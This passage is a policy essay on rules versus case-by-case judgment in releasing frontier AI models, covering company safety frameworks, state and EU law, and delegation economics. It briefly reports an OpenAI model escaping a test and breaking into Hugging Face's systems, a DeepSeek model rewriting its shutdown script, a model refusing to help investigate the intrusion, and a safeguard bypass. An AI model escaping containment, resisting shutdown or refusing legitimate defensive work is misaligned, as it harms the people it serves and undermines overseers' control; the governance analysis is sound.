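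The security requirement worked less well. Staff disagreed about whether it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the model's weights. Karnofsky thought that if it did, the company couldn't meet it in the time available, and that otherwise the target was achievable but not ambitious. The company worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its network. He thought this was a reasonable bet but worried that it had come at the expense of duller improvements across the company. Staff generally understood the next level of the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or nearly doing so. The earlier urgency disappeared because nothing people could do seemed likely to be enough.

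He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He suggested that a runner will finish a five-kilometer race faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

This is one insider's account of one company, and the jailbreak story supports firm commitments as much as it counts against them. The lesson that targets should be achievable also seems sound for goals but doubtful for limits. A rule against opening unsafe bridges is not flawed just because engineers cannot make a bridge safe by its opening day. A target chosen because staff can reach it will get work done, but reaching it does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable. Karnofsky's redesign partly reflects this by separating the company's plans for its own work from its recommendations for the whole industry, which still describe what it would take to keep risk low.

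Some opponents of deciding model by model accept part of the case for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it had promised to. He added that a company must still answer for breaking a promise, and for making one it was inevitably going to break. That leaves open how many of its commitments a company should expect to regret.

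### Benefits withheld

Anyone who decides model by model can take into account what people lose when a model is withheld. Cybersecurity defenders experienced some of this loss after a US government order in June 2026. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 12, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The company believed the order stemmed from research into a way around Fable's safeguards.

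Two days later, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that it was dangerous to "pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing. The government partly relented. According to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, the company was restoring access for select organizations by June 27.

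Some of the signatories run or work for security companies, which had their own reasons for wanting the models back. Their complaint is still plausible, but it is an odd argument for discretion, because the order was itself a judgment about two particular models, which the government justified by citing national security. Rules would make it easier to provide the "open, scientific and transparent process" the signatories asked for, and the "clear guiding principles" requested by another critic, the security executive William Wright.

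Losses also occur when a model is available but refuses to help. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, notes that few organizations could have switched so quickly. Attackers avoid the problem by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

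Like the fifty-exploit rule, the filter was too broad. But individual judgment would not have helped Hugging Face much during a break-in if it had to wait for someone to review its request. A rule giving vetted defenders access in advance would have served it better. The loss of a model's benefits is a strong argument against rules that ignore that loss, and against slow procedures, whether they rely on fixed rules or individual judgment.

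### What rivals and open models already offer

The other main argument in the June letter was about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway. The signatories agreed that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. But they said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could already identify insecure code equally well. Anthropic likewise said that the reported bypass of Fable's safeguards had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

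If attackers would do 15 units of harm with a new model but 12 with the models they already have, refusing to release it prevents only 3. A threshold fixed two years earlier can't account for this, because the people who set it didn't know what others would have released by now. The right decision about a model may even change from refusal in April to release in October because of what others have released in between.

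The same subtraction applies to benefits, though. If existing models are equivalent, defenders can use them too, and lose little when the government takes away the new one. The letter's claims that the abilities are widely available and that removing them is dangerous are therefore in some tension. They could both hold on Bianco's account, in which attackers can use whatever model is handy, while many defenders depend on a few cloud providers and cannot easily switch. Losing one model might then hurt defenders more than attackers, even when the alternatives are just as good.

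How models compare also depends on which ability is being compared. A model that can identify insecure code may be far worse at attacking it, as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained.

A larger difficulty appears when many developers use the argument in turn. Imagine that everyone releases a model if it adds less than 5 of harm to what is already available, and that each new model adds 4. After five releases attackers can do 20 more harm than before, and nobody has approved a step larger than 4. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Case-by-case judgment is especially prone to this drift, because the decision-maker is looking at one case. (Whether a careful company should hold back while its rivals press on is a related question, and it weighed heavily in Anthropic's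 change of policy.)

A rule can take marginal risk into account. For example, it might forbid general access to any model that writes more than twice as many exploits as the best open-weight model. The rule would fix the multiple in advance, but the threshold would rise as open-weight models improved, unless someone also set a ceiling. The argument from marginal risk therefore counts against fixed, absolute thresholds but not relative ones.

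### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky concedes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". Anthropic's new policy requires the company to publish risk reports and plans for reducing risk, but does not ensure that either will be good. If other companies copied the policy, they could meet its terms with perfunctory documents.

He answers that outsiders can compare the documents companies publish, so a company that does the job well puts pressure on the rest. He adds that an indifferent company would abandon even a firm commitment as soon as keeping it became expensive.

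The first answer depends on how much outsiders can see and how much they care, and Karnofsky acknowledges that outside pressure will vary with public concern about AI. The second is persuasive about voluntary promises, but it doesn't apply to laws, which a company can't drop when they become expensive to follow.

He also says that if governments wanted to keep risk low, he would recommend a system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Developers would have to make a case that a model's risks were low, addressing certain required topics, but could choose how to make it. This seems a better way to decide model by model than leaving the decision to companies. A developer that did nothing would not get permission, and a regulator could still take account of the hospital, the combined attack tool and the models already on the market. Much would depend on how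 the regulator treated a model that nobody had shown to be either safe or dangerous.

The regulator would then be free to do nothing, since it could accept a weak case. Time inconsistency would also return whenever a useful model was ready before safeguards that were slow to build.

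## Positions in between: limits, escape clauses and rules added over time

The approval system that Karnofsky would recommend to governments fixes the topics a developer must address but leaves the decision to judgment. Most policies that now govern AI models also mix fixed rules with judgment. They differ in which part they fix, who may depart from it, and what consequences that person faces for doing so. Those consequences matter as much as the wording, because a developer has little reason to build safeguards to meet a rule if its enforcer can drop it without consequence.

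### Standards first, rules later

A legislature that knows little about a technology can begin with standards and replace them with rules as it learns. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI, though it calls standards "principles". The law would first require developers to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how each company did so, and practices that worked would gradually become specific requirements. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the paper on risk thresholds, which likewise left much to judgment for the time being.

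The level of detail can be chosen separately for each requirement. A detailed rule makes sense when people understand the risk well, know what behavior would reduce it, and place a high value on legal certainty. It is less necessary when companies' incentives match the public interest. Who should write the details depends mainly on who has the expertise and who can update the text quickly.

Schuett and his co-authors applied this to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government list. They thought reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want and companies have reasons to withhold it. They placed security requirements in the middle. They thought requirements for testing dangerous abilities had to stay general, because the prompting and tools needed to bring out a model's full ability vary by model, and the developer's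 staff know these best. By this reasoning, governments could have required developers to report their exploit counts in 2024, but the fifty-exploit limit would have been premature.

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific a duty should be when a company's interests diverge from the public's, and the answer is unclear. Such a company can't be trusted with a vague duty, but it may also game a precise one. Their example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that cut emissions when it detected an official test.

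The paper's recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, and the paper says a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of them are wrong. The most important is probably that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can specify good ones. This seems right, since an official may recognize a weak safety argument without being able to write a strong one. But the official still needs expertise and access to the company, so the paper also urges governments to build capacity quickly. If they don't, developers will have a vague duty that nobody can enforce.

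American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements toward more general ones, starting in the 1990s. The Three Mile Island accident had shown that the detailed requirements did not prevent major accidents, and critics still considered them too burdensome. Schuett and his co-authors explain that regulators started out knowing more than industry because the US military had developed the technology first. In AI the companies know more, which is a good reason to start with standards, though the nuclear case shows that a government can start with rules and loosen them later.

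A bigger weakness is that "over time" sets no deadline, so a developer that expects the vague early period to last has no reason to start on a safeguard that takes two years to build. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, addressed this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 proposal for federal law. Under the proposal, a regulator would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. The technical requirements could loosen as safety research advanced, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's.

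A floor that only rises gives developers a reason to start early. It also preserves mistakes, because if regulators set a margin needlessly high in one cycle, their successors cannot lower it. Under the proposal, the whole scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is a long time to leave an error uncorrected in this field.

Developers may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which it defines as the forefront of research and practice "that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025, a model framework that draws on the code). This duty tightens as the forefront advances, without anyone amending the code. Korobkin's analysis suggested that companies could all lower their precautions together if the law required only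 what others do. A duty to match the forefront makes this harder, because one careful developer raises the requirement for the rest.

### A hard limit with judgment inside it

Another mixed design forbids the worst outcomes and leaves the rest to judgment. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat one level of risk as unacceptable and a much lower one as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators judge whether they have. The advantage of such a limit over a full rule or full discretion depends on how likely the people who choose it are to set it at the right level.

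The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets conditions on development as well as release. A model at the "High" level of dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. The company's leadership decides whether a model has reached either level.

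The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, announced a more elaborate scheme on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the 12-page policy requires separate approvals for a hosted service and for open weights. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with mediocre overall scores may still lead in one dangerous skill.

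DeepSeek uses the comparison to put the model in one of three tiers. An L1 model is weaker than the best open model, and DeepSeek can publish its weights under ordinary procedures. An L2 model matches or beats the best open model but trails the leading closed models. It needs a "red-line analysis", further precautions, and approval from the company's ethics committee. An L3 model has caught up with the leading closed models in at least one of the four areas, and DeepSeek will withhold its weights unless the analysis shows a margin of safety below the red line. The red lines refer to a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

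These tiers move with the market, so they take account of marginal risk. They also address much of the drift in which each release adds a little harm and nobody approves a large step. An L1 model can't raise the level of what is openly available, because a stronger model is already out. Only L2 and L3 models can, and they have to stay below the red line. DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press.

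But DeepSeek does not control what its rivals publish. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the weights of its model Kimi K3, which had beaten every rival on a leaderboard for one kind of programming. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a former White House adviser, now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released this way. Each such release can move a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1 immediately, without any red-line analysis. If a rival publishes a model that is past the red line, DeepSeek is allowed to publish any model that is slightly weaker.

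The limit is also less firm than it looks. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of how far its most capable models fall below the red line. Outsiders would therefore learn that a model had stayed below the line, but not by how much.

### Who has to prove the case

Decision-makers often can't tell whether a model is dangerous, so the default matters. Suppose tests on ten models show that three are safe and two are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other five. Eight models are released if a regulator must prove danger to stop a release, but only three if the developer must prove safety.

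A presumption against release also gives developers a reason to test their models, because they have to prove safety. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, a developer would gain by leaving its model untested, since an unresolved case would count in its favor. The incentive to test is attractive in AI because developers have the best access to their models and the most skilled testers. However, the presumption also blocks useful models. If four of the five unresolved models are harmless, it withholds those four to stop one dangerous one. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do and whether anyone could reverse its release.

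The argument is therefore strongest for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, largely because nobody can take back a published model. DeepSeek's L3 tier is a presumption of this kind, and Google DeepMind applies one to hosted models too. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical level of ability is released to the public only after a company body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

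ARI proposes a presumption in favor of stopping. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. This would keep developers from gaining by prolonging a dispute, but officials could then hold up a harmless model by refusing to be satisfied, so someone else would need the power to decide.

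At both DeepSeek and Google DeepMind, the company's own people try to rebut the presumption and also judge whether it has been rebutted. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. A product manager who wants the model released could therefore help decide whether the company has proved it safe.

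### An escape clause with a price

A rule sometimes gives an obviously wrong answer. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political economist Susanne Lohmann showed how a government could allow for this without giving up the benefits of the rule. In her model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. She found that the best penalty is greater than zero but finite.

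The same reasoning applies to the regulator who has promised to refuse models without safeguards. Releasing the unprotected model in the earlier example would gain society 5. If a similar model occasionally arrived in an emergency, say when criminals were attacking hospitals everywhere through flaws that only this model could find, releasing it would gain 30. The regulator will set the rule aside only when the gain is larger than *c*, the loss the regulator takes by doing so, measured on the same scale.

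| Cost of setting the rule aside | Ordinary model (gain of 5) | Emergency model (gain of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 | Released, so developers skip safeguards | Released |
| *c* = 15 | Refused | Released |
| *c* = 40 | Refused | Refused, at a loss of 30 |

Any cost between 5 and 30 leads to the right decision in both cases. Developers will still build safeguards as long as emergencies are rare. If an emergency occurs one time in ten, a developer that skips safeguards has a nine-in-ten chance of refusal. Safeguards are worth building once that chance reaches one in four, which is far lower.

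In Lohmann's model, the banker follows her own judgment in normal times, because overruling her on a small matter isn't worth the trouble to the government. In a severe downturn, she gives the government just enough of what it wants that overruling her still isn't worth the trouble. The government therefore influences policy without ever overruling her. By analogy, a head of safety whom the chief executive can overrule may approve a model because she expects to be overruled if she refuses. A record with no overrides could mean that the rule is holding, or that the person enforcing it gives in early.

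Several AI companies have written escape clauses that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser and says that the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic also at one stage allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

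The argument for such clauses is marginal risk: a company that holds back alone may lose customers and influence while preventing very little harm. But a rival's release is a poor trigger for an exception, because competitors release models often and by choice. In Lohmann's model, the government accepts a penalty to overrule its central banker only in an unusually bad recession, which nobody chose. One careless release can also trigger several clauses in turn, if OpenAI lowers its requirements in response and a third company then cites OpenAI to justify lowering its own. Having to announce the change discourages it somewhat, but least when rivals have already done the same and the announcement surprises nobody.

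ARI proposes an escape clause in the other direction, for models that satisfy every rule but still turn out to be an imminent threat. A senior official named in the law could order a developer to stop at once, or recall a model already in use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this procedure, the June 12 order against Anthropic would have lapsed on June 15 unless the government had gone to court by then. In fact, on June 27 Anthropic was restoring access for only some organizations.

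### Fixed procedure, free outcome

A policy can also leave the decision open and fix only the steps that come before it. It might require outside testing, a waiting period, written reasons, or the signature of a named person. Writing such a policy takes much less foresight than setting a threshold. Anthropic's rules did not cover what Mythos Preview could do to browsers, but a requirement for a month of outside testing would have applied to that model whatever its dangers were.

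The US government took an intermediate position in June 2026. According to The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*, an executive order directed agencies to maintain a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government secure access to such a model for up to 30 days before wider release, and may help choose trusted partners who get it early. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

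Besides giving people time to think, a waiting period makes it easier to insist on better safeguards. If every release comes after a 30-day wait anyway, a filter that takes three weeks to build adds no delay. Trusted partners can spend the same weeks fixing the flaws the model finds. (Anthropic's recent promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own capabilities research is a shorter pause of this kind.) A safeguard that takes a year would still delay release, so time inconsistency remains a problem in that case.

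In the American version, the benchmark is secret, so a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered and has to ask. By Kaplow's definition a secret benchmark could still be a rule, because someone set its content in advance, but it doesn't give developers useful notice. The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it sounds. The Default State, a newsletter, points out that a large developer that ignores a national security request risks its reputation and invites legislation. ARI went further in August, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was arguing for a law to replace this practice, so it had reason to use strong language, but the June order against Anthropic fits the description.

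California's law, SB 53, also sets fixed procedures. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. The developer sets its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature originally passed a version that forbade releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. ARI objects that state laws of this type do not guarantee that a company's framework is adequate.

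The EU asks more of signatories to its code of practice, who must define tiers of risk and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Under the METR model framework, which marks the passages that come from SB 53, the developer compares its test results with the tiers, then checks whether its safeguards are effective enough for the level of risk it has measured. An earlier METR version (2025) includes trigger points for testing throughout development and estimates of when the developer may reach the next tier. The developer makes the first judgment about what risk is acceptable, but since August 2026 the European Commission has itself been able to examine a model and to restrict or recall it.

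The penalties differ even more than the duties. California can fine a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01 percent of revenue. The EU can fine the same developer up to 3 percent, or $300 million. Considered only as a business cost, California's fine is far too low to deter a company that wants to release its main product, so the law must also rely on public embarrassment.

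| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who may depart, and at what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) | Tiers relative to rivals' models; tests without filters before open release | Where the red line falls for a given model; how large a margin is enough | DeepSeek; no stated penalty |
| US executive order (June 2026) | A classified benchmark; access for up to 30 days | Whether the developer takes part, and what follows from the tests | The developer; official displeasure |
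| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties to test, reduce risk and report; tiers that the developer defines | What risk is acceptable | Nobody may depart from the Act; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a report on each model | The thresholds | The developer may rewrite its framework if it gives reasons; up to $1 million per violation |
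| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework; reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The thresholds | As in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Two levels of dangerous ability, with safeguards for each | Whether a model has reached a level, and whether safeguards suffice | OpenAI, if a rival releases without safeguards; public acknowledgment |
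| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Critical levels of ability; a safety case before release | Whether the safety case is good enough | Google DeepMind, if others don't adopt similar protocols; no stated penalty |
| ARI's proposal (August 2026) | Federal minimum requirements that never loosen; a named officer responsible for each framework | Details in each cycle; whether a threat is imminent | Officials may block a model that meets the rules, but must go to court within 72 hours |

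### Exceptions that swallow rules, and procedures that become rituals

Defenders of firm rules distrust all of these designs because each allows exceptions, and people under pressure will find reasons to use them. If a company may relax its safeguards when a rival misbehaves, it will look for a rival that has misbehaved. Like Schauer's police officer, the company would in effect have the power to revise the rule.

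It is hard to defend the company frameworks against this objection. OpenAI would decide for itself whether its rivals had changed the risks, and it would benefit from concluding that they had. A company could escape its own policy even more easily by taking it down. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site also known as Guancha, reported that DeepSeek's policy had disappeared from the company's website on December 4, the day after its publication. DeepSeek may simply have been correcting the document, but nothing obliged it to say so, whereas a developer under California's law has to keep its framework posted and explain any material change.

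The objection is weaker when the person who wants an exception has to persuade someone else. Under the ARI proposal, an official who stops a model must convince a judge, and the order expires if the official does nothing. A rule can survive exceptions if they expire and an outsider grants them. If a rule allowed no exceptions, a government facing the hospital emergency would probably break it anyway, and would then have no agreed way of returning to it.

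People who favor judgment complain that fixed steps become a formality. Staff fill in the template and the committee approves it without anyone thinking hard about the model. A 30-day testing window, for example, can pass without anyone running a demanding test. Schuett and colleagues list a "box-ticking attitude" among the main weaknesses of specific rules, and Karnofsky feared the same from rigid safety policies.

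Some steps are much easier than others to complete without real effort. DeepSeek's policy tells the company to consider releasing an L2 model in phases, and a five-minute discussion would satisfy that. The policy also requires tests with the service's outside filters switched off, since people who download the weights do not get those filters. Such tests produce useful information even if the evaluator has little interest in them. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them. A committee that approves a release after seeing results like these has something specific to explain.

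The other sign that a procedure works is that it sometimes stops a company from going ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety requirements, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is a single case that the company itself reported. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The pause is a fairly mild test of that, because no customer was waiting for the model.

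## Can a good threshold be written before the model exists?

Any limit set in advance depends on a guess about models that nobody has built yet. Defenders of rules think the guess can be good enough, and defenders of judgment think it usually can't. They disagree partly about whether a good rule is worth the work of writing it, since that work may be wasted, and partly about how accurate the guess must be to beat a person who has seen the model but is under pressure to release it. Economists have fairly precise answers to both questions for simple cases. Real AI thresholds are only about three years old, and several are already outdated.

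### The price of writing early

Kaplow points out that rules usually take more work to write than standards, while standards take more work to apply. Whoever writes a rule has to study every kind of case it covers, including some that may never arise. A standard such as "acceptable risk" lets its writer skip that work, but then somebody has to do part of it for each decision. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 to apply, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 to apply. After *n* decisions, the rule has taken 100 + *n* hours and the standard 10 + 10*n*. The totals are equal at ten decisions, and after that the rule takes less work.

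Frontier models now appear often enough to make a rule worthwhile. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At 15 a year, a rule that covered all of them would reach ten decisions in eight months. A rule for a single company would take longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI had tested Fable 5.2. That is at least five models in under ten months, so a rule for Anthropic alone would need more than a year and a half to reach ten decisions.

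These counts leave out the times developers consult a rule when they plan. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can learn it easily.

On the argument so far, a faster pace of releases favors rules, but it also makes them outdated sooner. Suppose a rule needs complete rewriting after every *k* decisions, while "acceptable risk" never does. Each decision then costs 1 + 100/*k* under the rule and, in the long run, about 10 under the standard, so the rule must last at least 12 decisions to cost less. At the rates above, 12 decisions take nearly ten months for a rule covering the whole industry and about two years for Anthropic's own. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organization GovAI. That is a revision about every seven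 months, though not every revision changed the thresholds.

On cost alone, then, an industry-wide rule is more likely to be worthwhile than a company's private one. Cheaper revision also helps a great deal, since a rule that costs 50 to rewrite instead of 100 has to last for only six decisions.

All these costs are invented, and the low cost of applying the rule may be the least realistic. If evaluators need several weeks to count exploits properly, raising the cost of each use to 6, the original rule needs 23 decisions instead of 11 to become the less costly option. In any case, drafting costs are small compared with the harm from releasing or withholding the wrong model, so it matters more which approach makes smaller errors.

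### Capping the decision-maker

Economists compare those errors with a model of delegation. Suppose the right level of access for an AI model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0, which is no release, to 1, which is the widest access that is ever right. Nobody knows the right level before the AI model exists. Once it exists, the decision-maker sees the level exactly, but pressure leads her to allow *b* more access than is right. The loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the right one, so an error twice as large counts four times as much.

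A rule that fixes access at the midpoint, 0.5, takes no account of anything learned later, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A person who knows the facts and judges freely is always wrong by *b*, for a loss of *b*². Free judgment therefore does better than the fixed rule if the person is under moderate pressure, with *b* below about 0.29, but worse if the pressure is heavy.

There is a better option than either, which is to let the decision-maker choose freely up to a cap, *c*. The cap matters only when she would otherwise go above it, which happens when the right level is higher than *c* − *b*. In those cases access will be *c* whatever the facts are, so *c* should be the average of the right levels in that range. The range runs from *c* − *b* to 1, and its average is halfway between them:

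*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*

With this cap, the decision-maker still chooses too much by *b* whenever the right level is below 1 − 2*b*. In the remaining cases, a share 2*b* of the total, the right level is spread evenly around the cap and the average loss is *b*²/3. The total is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*(*b*²/3) = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

| Pressure (*b*) | Loss with access fixed at 0.5 | Loss with free judgment | Best cap | Loss with judgment under the cap |
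|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.2, capped judgment is clearly the best of the three. At 0.4, the cap prevents a disaster, but the remaining judgment is worth little more than a fixed rule. At 0.5, the cap applies in every case, leaving no discretion.

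Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, prove that no more complicated menu of permitted choices would do better here. Their example is a company headquarters that relies on a regional manager who knows local conditions but wants too large a factory. They note that this classic result dates to the 1970s.

Economists have found the same pattern in less artificial settings. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who will be tempted to overspend but will also learn how badly she needs the money. It gives the conditions under which her best commitment is a minimum level of saving. Even when those conditions fail, the best plan gives her no freedom when her needs are greatest. If left free then, she would spend more than her earlier self would approve of in any circumstances, so the freedom has no value. The decision-maker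 in the access example would likewise sometimes choose more than 1, which is never right.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar result for a central bank that has information about the economy that the public lacks. The best policy is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap should be tighter when time inconsistency is severe and the bank's private information matters little. In the extreme case, the bank should have no discretion. The central bank in the model has the same goals as society, so the argument for a cap does not depend on the decision-maker being greedy.

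This is partly encouraging for writing thresholds early, because whoever writes a cap does not need to know the right level of access for any particular model. She needs to know the range of levels that might be right and how far pressure will push the person deciding. She can study the effect of pressure before the model exists, because it depends on people and institutions.

She can also misjudge the pressure somewhat without doing worse than free judgment, especially if she underestimates it. If she expects *b* to be 0.2 and writes a cap of 0.8, but it turns out to be 0.4, the loss is 0.088, much less than the 0.160 from free judgment. Any cap looser than the best one is better than none. If she expects 0.4 and writes 0.6, but the pressure is only 0.2, the loss is 0.040, the same as under free judgment, and a tighter cap would have done worse. An author who is unsure about the pressure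 should therefore probably lean toward a loose cap, at least when the two kinds of error are equally serious.

All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows something outsiders can't verify. Amador and colleagues note that if outsiders could verify how badly the person needed the money, a contract could tie her spending to her needs and prevent any harm from temptation. In the 2003 working-paper version of their article, Athey and colleagues say that economists regarded the debate as settled in favor of rules for cases where the central bank has no private information. The equivalent for AI would be a detailed rule setting access according to each model's measured abilities. Better independent testing would therefore strengthen the case for rules, although people often describe it as a way to inform judgment.

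### What the delegation model omits

The most important omission is that developers can game the measurement. A plain cap on access is hard to evade because anyone can see whether a company has opened a model to all its customers. But most AI policies restrict access only for models that score above some line, and the developer usually runs the test. The pressure to release that the cap was meant to contain can then affect the score.

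Suppose *b* is 0.2 and the decision-maker can shade the results enough that a cap of 0.8 works like a cap of 1. The loss then rises from 0.029 to 0.035, which removes half of the cap's advantage over free judgment. Whoever writes the rule could anticipate this and set the cap at 0.6. That would be right for developers who shade their results, but an honest developer would be held to 0.6 and do no better than with free judgment. Shading is also more tempting when the consequences of crossing a threshold are severe. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since this would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

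The example also leaves out honest mistakes, and including them strengthens the case for rules. The decision-maker in the example sees the right level of access exactly, but people judging a real model can misread it. Suppose she misreads it by 0.2, too high or too low equally often, and pressure adds another 0.2. Her errors are then 0.4 and 0, and her average loss is 0.080, almost as high as the loss from a rule that ignores the facts.

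Squared error also treats too much access and too little as equally bad. If too much access does four times as much harm as too little by the same amount, the same calculation gives a best cap of 1 − 2*b*, which is 0.6 instead of 0.8 when *b* is 0.2. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the ratio may be far higher than four, in which case leaning toward a loose cap would be bad advice.

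The pressure to release is also unlikely to be constant. *Random Cap* (2026), which analyzes a related model, describes constant bias as a more restrictive assumption than squared loss. The more useful an AI model is, the more pressure there will probably be to release it, and if its useful abilities are also its dangerous ones, the decision-maker will be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

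A developer controls access to a model by choosing both how many people can use it and how strictly to filter their requests. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example in which a decision-maker with a large bias makes two choices. A limit on the total leaves the decision-maker some useful freedom, whereas separate caps would leave none. A release policy could similarly let a company serve more customers if it filtered more strictly.

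Conditions also carry over from one decision to the next. In the model used by Athey and colleagues, each period's shock is unrelated to the previous one. Halac and Yared study governments whose circumstances persist. This is closer to AI, where a danger found in one model will probably appear in its successor. A developer's past claims would then be evidence about its current ones, and a cap set without considering them would waste that evidence.

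Finally, the range of right access levels can change. Suppose models become so dangerous that the right level is never above 0.5. With *b* at 0.2, the decision-maker will never choose more than 0.7. The old cap of 0.8 then has no effect, even though nobody has broken or changed it, and the best cap would be 0.3. We can check the record to see whether this happens to real thresholds.

### Not shown safe, not shown dangerous

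In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters and tighter security. According to Karnofsky, the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Its tests had not shown that a model was dangerous, and more than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

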